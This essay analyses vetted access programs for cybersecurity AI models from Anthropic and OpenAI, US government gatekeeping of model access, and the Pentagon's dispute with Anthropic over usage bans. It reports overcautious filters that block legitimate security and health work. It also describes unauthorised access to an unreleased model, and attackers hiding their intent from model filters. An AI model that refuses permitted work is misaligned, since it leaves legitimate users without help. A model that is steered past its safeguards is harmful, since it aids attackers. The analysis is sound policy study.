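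A default has less influence on a customer that already has a clear preference. Washington County's sheriff dropped Amazon's 80% threshold and used practically none, and most agencies told Axon they wouldn't use the planted errors. The average effect also isn't evidence that defaults prevent wrongful arrests better than training does, because the studies measured which option people chose, not how well they did a job.

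The way software presents its results can affect even specialists who never change the settings. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a print appeared near the top of a computer-generated list of possible matches. A vendor could shuffle the list for every customer in one update, which would be much easier than training every examiner to ignore the order.

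### What vendor training changes

The evidence that training affects users is strongest for what they know and believe. The Braidwood inquiry concluded that TASER International's materials had led officers to think the weapon was always safe, though nobody had tested the officers before and after the course. If a vendor's materials can spread a mistaken belief, they can presumably teach a simple rule too.

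There is much less reason to expect a short vendor course to improve skill. Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven face-matching courses and tested four, but not the two that came from a private biometrics company. The Marshals Service relies on Clearview to teach its staff how to interpret matches. GAO confirmed that all three users had taken the course, but did not confirm that it had made them more accurate.

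Little research has measured whether training makes people follow a rule under pressure. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial worked on invented cases, with no patient waiting. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. They analysed results from 592 people, but mainly measured what people intended to ask. The Post examined real arrests but didn't report which officers had taken a course. GAO knew who had taken one, but not what they did with their matches.

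Staff at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) must already record the results of every face recognition search in the case file. If HSI introduced its next course in a few offices at a time, in random order, it could compare how often trained and untrained investigators found independent evidence before making an arrest.

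## Vetted access to AI models for cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

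The same knowledge of a security flaw that lets a defender fix it also lets an attacker write an *exploit*, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders write exploits too, because a working one proves that the flaw is real. Security firms also sell *penetration tests*, in which their staff attack a client's systems with permission. A model that refuses all requests to help with exploits or attacks is of little use to security professionals, but one that accepts them all would help criminals.

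Anthropic and OpenAI both vet customers and relax their models' safeguards for those who pass. Applicants must complete far more paperwork than police officers who signed up for Clearview, so someone is more likely to read the written rules.

### OpenAI's form and addendum

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later made it part of a larger program called Daybreak. There are now two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general models refuse less often when a customer does defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, includes models built for cybersecurity, and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions.

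An organisation applies to OpenAI through an online form that asks who it is, who is applying and what it wants to do. The person applying declares that the answers are correct, that they have authority to sign, and that they have obtained every internal approval the program requires. OpenAI takes that person's word for the employer's approval, then checks their government ID and some basic business details. Clearview's trials let officers sign up without involving their employers.

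Submitting the form also means accepting an addendum to the contract. Its main terms, as OpenAI published them, are these:

- **Answers.** The customer guarantees that everything on the form is true and must report any material change. A false answer is a material breach of the contract.
- **Uses.** Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes".
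- **Credentials.** OpenAI approves particular accounts, users and API keys (the codes that let software send requests to a model). The customer answers for everything done with them and may not share or resell them without written consent.
- **Reporting.** The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised access or any use outside the approved purposes.
- **Consequences.** OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third parties' claims arising from a violation, without the usual cap on its liability. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

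The duty to report has no obvious counterpart in the police cases. Flock's customers mostly learned about forbidden searches from reporters or kept quiet about the ones they noticed. A security manager who finds a colleague misusing Daybreak has a contractual reason to report it. But a customer that reports its own staff risks suspension and possibly a large bill, so I expect more reports of stolen passwords than of employee misuse.

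In *Request Daybreak Access*, the current version of the form, OpenAI writes that its identification measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It uses them together with the safeguards in its models.

### A new customer's first day on Daybreak

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what happens next. Suppose a hospital's security team has applied:

1. The team's contact gets an email from Persona, an identity-checking company, and verifies the business.
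2. OpenAI runs its own checks and decides which tier the hospital may use.
3. An administrator receives a welcome email once the account is ready.
4. The Daybreak controls are off at first. The administrator turns them on for chosen users or projects, and some users must also flip a switch of their own before making a request.
5. The team runs a test, then starts a "bounded" first job, such as scanning one collection of code. It should already have named the person who will run the job and the person who will review it.

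Mountain View's police say they had never heard of the setting that opened their cameras to the whole country. That would be hard to repeat with vetted AI access, because reduced safeguards take effect only after an administrator finds the control and uses it. OpenAI has also tightened the default for software that doesn't specify a safeguard level. With earlier models, such software could get the most permissive level the customer was approved for. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets the standard safeguards, according to OpenAI.

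In the fifth step, the team runs a test by asking the model to write a working exploit for a flaw published in 2025. Like Clearview's suggestion that officers start with a selfie, this is sensible because the team knows the right answer and harms nobody if it runs the test on its own machine. But it also means that a new customer first learns how to get the model to comply. The guide then explains at length why the model might still refuse. The rules limiting use to systems the customer owns or has permission to test come near the end, in a list of "operating boundaries".

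OpenAI's guides are also unclear about whether security firms can use the models for client work. The overview lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A penetration tester who had read only the overview could reasonably think that client work was allowed. OpenAI has a separate partner program for products that serve outside customers, whose members include Cisco and Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

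### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed.

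A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the public that passes some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. It offered a single level of access, without Mythos, until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three tiers that all include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the details:

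| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
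| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing's members move to the top tier. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applies to everyone. Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices.

The list also includes "any request with stated malicious intent", which applies only when users disclose their intent. Flock's users taught each other that a candid reason for a search gets noticed, and an attacker has even less incentive to be candid with a model.

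Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own code and systems. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff use the model and the client sees only finished results that staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

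Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access to a model as the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer it. A tool that returns only suggested patches gives that user much less to work with. Some risk remains, since a list of flaws in a popular open-source program would also help someone planning to attack it.

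Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards, which stay on in every tier. A researcher whose work they block would need a separate arrangement.

### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that they do security testing professionally. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic prefers links that it can verify independently, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

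It handles other conditions quite differently:

| Condition | How Anthropic establishes it |
|---|---|
| The applicant is who they say they are | Checks identity or business details |
| A red team has relevant experience | Reviews certificates, public records or redacted reports |
| Red team staff have had background checks and use company-controlled devices | The organisation attests to it |
| The organisation stays within its user limit | In Anthropic's developer console, the software counts users and cuts off everyone if there are too many |
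| An in-house red team has permission for each test | The organisation confirms that someone with authority approves tests in advance |
| Users know the program's rules | No check among the application or set-up steps |

The user limit is the only rule in the table that is enforced automatically. If an administrator adds a 76th red teamer, the whole organisation loses its special access until somebody leaves, so administrators are likely to remember the limit.

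Defense Access requires much less proof. An organisation verifies its business, describes its work and attests to two security controls, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Individuals can also apply after an identity check, which makes sense for volunteers who maintain open-source software. But an employee could probably get reduced safeguards on a personal account without telling their employer, much as police officers did with Clearview. Anthropic would at least know who the employee was.

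Anthropic also considers who will ultimately benefit. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* said the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or repurpose them. In the earlier cases, by contrast, vendors courted police departments hardest.

### An approval email from September 2026

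On 2 September 2026, Anthropic approved an applicant from a company called Fintable under the older, single-level program. The approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), has since become public. The Safeguards Team sent it from a "no-reply" address.

The email begins by saying that dual-use work such as basic penetration testing will "no longer be blocked by default". It says that the approval covers only the uses described in the application, that monitoring continues, and that Anthropic may narrow or revoke the approval. Ransomware development and mass data theft stay blocked. Roughly half of the email then explains what to do if the model still refuses legitimate work. It asks the reader to check first that they are in the right account, then that the activity isn't prohibited, and only then to fill in a form to report a false positive. The email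 ends by thanking the reader for their work in defensive security.

Clearview pressed officers to search more and recruit colleagues, and Ring's staff praised police for posting. Anthropic set no target for use, asked for no referrals, and put the limits in the body of the message, whereas Clearview had put a disclaimer at the bottom. This is clearly better onboarding than most of the police got.

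The email still leaves out the most important rule, which is that the user needs the owner's permission before testing a system. It also doesn't repeat the uses described in the application, although the approval is limited to them. The approval covered a whole Anthropic account, so a colleague who joined later could inherit the relaxed safeguards without having seen the application or the email. Professional testers will already know about permission, but software developers who occasionally do security work may understand the rule less clearly, and the current Defense tier is explicitly open to them.

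This is a single email from before the October changes, and Anthropic may send something fuller now.

### Webinars, sales staff and free credits

Neither company's published steps include a course on the rules. Anthropic invited customers to a webinar about the new tiers on 14 October, but didn't make it a condition of access. OpenAI's guide mentions an "enablement session" in passing. The articles in *Daybreak*, OpenAI's help collection for the program, cover set-up, access and troubleshooting.

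I doubt this matters much for skill, given how little the short face-matching courses achieved, but it matters more for knowing the rules. A red teamer with a respected certificate may not know that Anthropic wants a second application before she uses Mythos for a client, or that OpenAI expects a report if a colleague goes beyond the approved uses. A short course can teach simple facts like these. By requiring training, Homeland Security Investigations got most of its Clearview users to complete it before their first search.

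Sales staff play a smaller part than they did in the police cases. OpenAI's overview states that a purchase alone cannot guarantee access, and its support staff cannot override a verification decision. But customers turn to account teams when they have problems with eligibility or set-up, and Anthropic's account teams also handle requests for exceptions.

Anthropic normally requires everyone in the program to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. In April it turned away customers whose contracts ruled this out, and its application form at the time, *Cyber Use Case*, referred them to their sales representative for more information. Some organisations now have an exemption, and Anthropic advises customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service to ask their account team about getting one. Nothing suggests that the account team makes the decision, but Anthropic is directing customers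 who want less monitoring to start with people whose job is to keep them happy.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and later offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Credits encourage heavy use, as Taser's free cameras did, and Anthropic intended to charge Glasswing's participants for Mythos Preview once the research preview ended. But heavy use also serves the program's purpose, because more scanning finds more flaws. Glasswing's members also had to be selected before they got access, whereas Clearview gave officers a free trial before anyone had vetted them.

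### What the classifiers enforce

A written policy can't influence users who haven't read it, but a classifier can still block their requests automatically. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's program, Anthropic sorts blocked requests into two groups. Approval under this scheme unlocks dual-use work, but not activities with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

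A model can't tell from a request alone whether the user has permission to test a system. If two people ask it to find a way into a retailer's payment server and both say they have permission, their requests look the same even if only one has a signed contract with the retailer. That contract makes the difference between a penetration test and a crime, but the model doesn't have access to it. Even a real contract may cover one server and not the one next to it. OpenAI's abuse policy correctly forbids going beyond the permission granted, but that rule is almost impossible for a filter to apply.

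The companies could check more than they do. When a customer links a cloud account, Anthropic makes them run a command to prove that they control it. Neither company describes a similar test for the systems a customer plans to attack. Such a test would be awkward for client work and old equipment, but it could cover a lot of routine testing of a company's own websites. A simpler option would be to ask for a reference to the written authorisation at the start of each job. A customer could make up the reference, as with Flock's case numbers, but an investigator could check it later.

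If a victim complains, retained data lets Anthropic look up what the customer asked for and compare it with the application. Reviewers may also notice a pattern that no single request reveals, such as a supposed in-house team probing a dozen unrelated companies. Exemptions from data retention weaken this protection. Only Bedrock customers with such an exemption can join the program, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program requires by default. Anthropic plans a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control.

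Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change how long the company keeps a customer's data. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models, API customers must by default restrict access to approved internet addresses. This is a good defence against a stolen API key, but it doesn't stop an approved employee at an approved address from attacking the wrong company.

### Complaints about blocked work

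Many defenders think the limits are too tight. While promoting his company's admission to Anthropic's program, Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", while defenders had been working with restricted models. Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn acknowledged that the filters on Fable 5 were deliberately conservative at launch and would divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

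Both companies warn that approved users will still have some requests blocked. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is of limited help with the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under it, so a hospital approved only for Blue gets fewer refusals on older models than on the best ones. Escape, a security firm that joined both programs in the same month, accepts some friction, writing that models are trained to hesitate over such requests "and they should".

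Customers can contest a blocked request more easily than a denial of access. Anthropic has a form for reporting false positives and says the reports help it refine its filters. OpenAI's support team will review a wrongly blocked request if the customer sends the details. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed verification. By November, it allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one, but support staff still couldn't explain the checks behind a refusal.

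Without figures on how many blocked requests were legitimate, it is hard to tell whether the filters are badly tuned or whether the people they inconvenience are just more likely to write about them. Both companies must have a rough idea from the reports they receive, and publishing it would help.

### Leaks and lost access

In the best-documented leak, a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Even perfect vetting of Glasswing partners would not have prevented this leak, because the weak point was on the vendor's side.

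OpenAI removed an unspecified number of individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Individuals also lose approval automatically if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key, a physical device that proves who is signing in. This rule protects against account theft more than against dishonest users.

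Both companies reserve the right to remove customers for misuse. Neither reports in its program guides how many it has removed, so outsiders can't tell whether misuse is rare or usually goes undetected. The ACLU makes the same complaint about Flock's audit tool.

### Verified status as a selling point

Companies that gain vetted access tend to announce it. A newsletter from AppSec Santa (2026) lists two such announcements from May, one by a company claiming to be the first in email security and the other by a company claiming to be the first in data security. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* came with a "landscape report" on how other companies were using the same access. *Ridge Security's Entry into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, from the industry analyst firm Futurum Group, describes the credibility that comes with membership as an emerging advantage in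 winning contracts.

Buyers can infer little from these announcements beyond the fact that Anthropic verified that the company exists and does security work. Anthropic didn't test the company's products, and under the October rules membership alone doesn't allow a firm to use its access for clients. Lambert said that verified access meant ArmorCode's customers "get an accurate picture of real risk". ArmorCode may well have had every permission it needed, but a customer couldn't tell that from the word "verified".

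The publicity could make the rules more effective, though. A firm that has told the market it is verified would lose its access if removed, and would also be embarrassed if people heard about it.

### The government's part in approving customers

Since June 2026, the US government has also helped decide who gets access. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for vetting advanced models before release. The order described participation as voluntary and stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, which frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*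 (2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been relaxed, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

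In July, CNBC's sources said that the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reports both accounts. They can be reconciled, because a company whose two best models the government had blocked the month before is unlikely to refuse, even if the program is formally voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument but accepts that the original restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

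Anthropic now says it reviews every Specialized Access application "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say this about the two lower tiers. The government has also influenced who can test the models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until US systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

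CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. That month companies were competing to become "trusted partners" with early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that nobody outside the administration understood how the process worked. A company left off the government's list had no published criteria to consult, whereas a testing firm that Anthropic turns down for Red Team Access can look up which certificate it was missing and reapply the following week.

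## Government customers that negotiate the rules

The US government buys AI models and helps decide who else gets them, and it can refuse terms that a police department would accept. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings.

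### The policy before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the policy for these users differed from the public one. By January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding).

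Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, and the California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included software that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

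The exceptions for government users were useful in practice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against the company, though the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

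At first the two bans didn't trouble the Pentagon either. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

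Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

A proposal for handling exceptions worsened the dispute. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have meant calling a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

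On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the courts media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

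It is still unclear what Claude did in the operation, or whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or the model's reliability. But because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, asking the contractor was one of the few ways it could learn whether users were following its policy. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might interfere, although it would be routine supervision if a vendor asked a police department the same thing.

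On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

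Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. He signed the formal documents on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

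The government soon narrowed its position. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

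| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute for national security systems (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
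| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not open disagreements over contract terms. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer it had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version.

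The appeals court took a broader view of the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's training shapes how each version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon would need new versions, so the court thought the risk was real even if the company meant well. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". She concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, which wouldn't include honestly enforcing a published restriction.

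The rulings are compatible as readings of two different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Pentagon's motive. The timing supports the appeals court, since Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting the term and acted when it passed. Lin's best evidence to the contrary is the Pentagon's own argument that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever its contract said. If the Pentagon believed that, getting Anthropic to sign wouldn't have removed the risk.

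On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

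### The case for each side

Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is replacing their judgement with its own. Such limits are also hard to apply in practice, because "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary and someone has to decide the borderline cases. If the supplier decides them, a commander can't be sure in advance which tools will be available. Having more suppliers makes this worse, since each could have its own list of limits.

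Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the two bans as limits on "high-level usage areas". His argument about weapons was largely about the product's limitations. A parachute maker can set a weight limit without making military decisions, and Anthropic knew more than its customer about how Claude fails.

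The argument about surveillance is more political. Some kinds of monitoring may be legal only because they were impractical when Congress wrote the law. Anthropic didn't want its model to make them practical before Congress had considered whether to allow them. Critics can fairly reply that Congress, rather than a vendor, should close that gap in the law, though Congress remains free to act when a vendor declines to help.

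The two principles conflict less than the rhetoric suggested. As Lin noted, nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. It could have bought a model with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic could have kept its policy and lost the business. This solution depends on competition, because if every leading AI company imposed the same two bans, the government would have no alternative supplier and the companies would in effect be making military policy.

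The Pentagon argued that ending its own contracts wasn't enough because Claude was also part of its contractors' systems. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to examining each contractor's use of Claude. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael hadn't mentioned the problem in his original memorandum.

Some of the judges' concerns apply to any supplier. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said of the model at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That risk is a good reason for the military to test AI models carefully, but a weaker reason to exclude one company and buy from its competitors.

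### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. A senior official, Jeremy Lewin, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the contract. The table compares its terms with the arrangement Anthropic had before the dispute:

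| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Contract bans mass surveillance of Americans | Contract bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | Contract bans independently directing them where law or policy requires human control |
| Technical limits | Monitoring software that can't block anything | Runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates |
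| What the company can check | Can't see prompts or risk scores | Says it can verify that its limits are respected |
| Company staff | Supply the model and respond to feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its weapons clause requires human control over a weapon only where the law or Pentagon policy already does. OpenAI's stated principle is broader and rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

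The surveillance terms are stronger, especially since OpenAI and the Pentagon added to them on 2 March. The new wording bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including tracking that uses personal data bought from companies. This addresses part of Amodei's worry about practices that existing law may permit. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

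OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the limits would still apply if the government later loosened those laws or policies. The published excerpts show this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite by its 2023 date. But the same clause also refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy is at the time.

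The agreement therefore relies heavily on its technical limits. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement rules out. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its signal, but less so for a weapon that stays connected or for software in a data centre that picks targets for other machines. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters to catch those uses, and like the filters in the cybersecurity programs, they can't determine from a prompt whether the user has the necessary authority.

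Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. OpenAI criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Lin's findings about Claude Gov support that criticism.

OpenAI also kept more control over its product than Anthropic had, because it can update a filter while the Pentagon is using the model, whereas Anthropic couldn't change a model once it was deployed. If the Pentagon was worried that a supplier might interfere with a military system, it had more reason to worry about OpenAI. It still accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the contract term than the technology. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the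 Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### Engineers who work inside the customer

OpenAI's agreement provides for "forward-deployed engineers", vendor employees who work alongside a customer to build the product into its systems. These engineers have far more contact with users than sales representatives or trainers do, and they can influence what a customer treats as normal before anyone has written a policy for the new system.

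An intelligence unit might ask one of these engineers for a tool that ranks people by how suspicious their travel looks. The engineer can ask whether the data includes Americans, require an analyst to approve each name, and add an audit log. If she does this at the design stage, every later user gets those limits by default.

The customer can also change the engineer's views. She shares the analysts' deadlines and hears about every request the model wrongly refuses. After a few months she may see the filters mainly as a source of complaints and press her own company to relax them. Sometimes she would be right to do so, as the CDC's experience suggests. But a vendor can adopt a customer's bad practices, as Amazon did when it promoted the Oregon sheriff's system.

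Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the vendor is influencing the customer or the customer is influencing the vendor. An engineer on a classified project can't freely describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, so she may have few people to consult if something worries her. OpenAI's plan to have cleared safety researchers "in the loop" could help, but the company doesn't explain whether they can stop a use they consider unsafe or only advise on it. It also matters whether managers judge the engineers by how much the customer uses the model, as vendors often judge customer success staff.

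### Near-free access and the cost of leaving

AI companies have also tried to win civilian government customers with very low prices. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced an agreement to deliver Claude to all three branches for $1. OpenAI made a similar $1 offer to federal agencies that month and included training through its online academy.

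Unlike Clearview's free trials, Anthropic's $1 offer went through the government's purchasing agency. But because the price is so low, an agency may still skip the usual discussion of whether it needs the tool and what staff should do with it.

The events of February 2026 tested how much agencies had come to depend on Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Health and Human Services, more cautiously, asked employees to work out which of their tasks depended on Claude. The agencies' speed suggests that many had not yet built much of their work around Claude, but it doesn't prove that few people used it, since the president's order required them to act fast.

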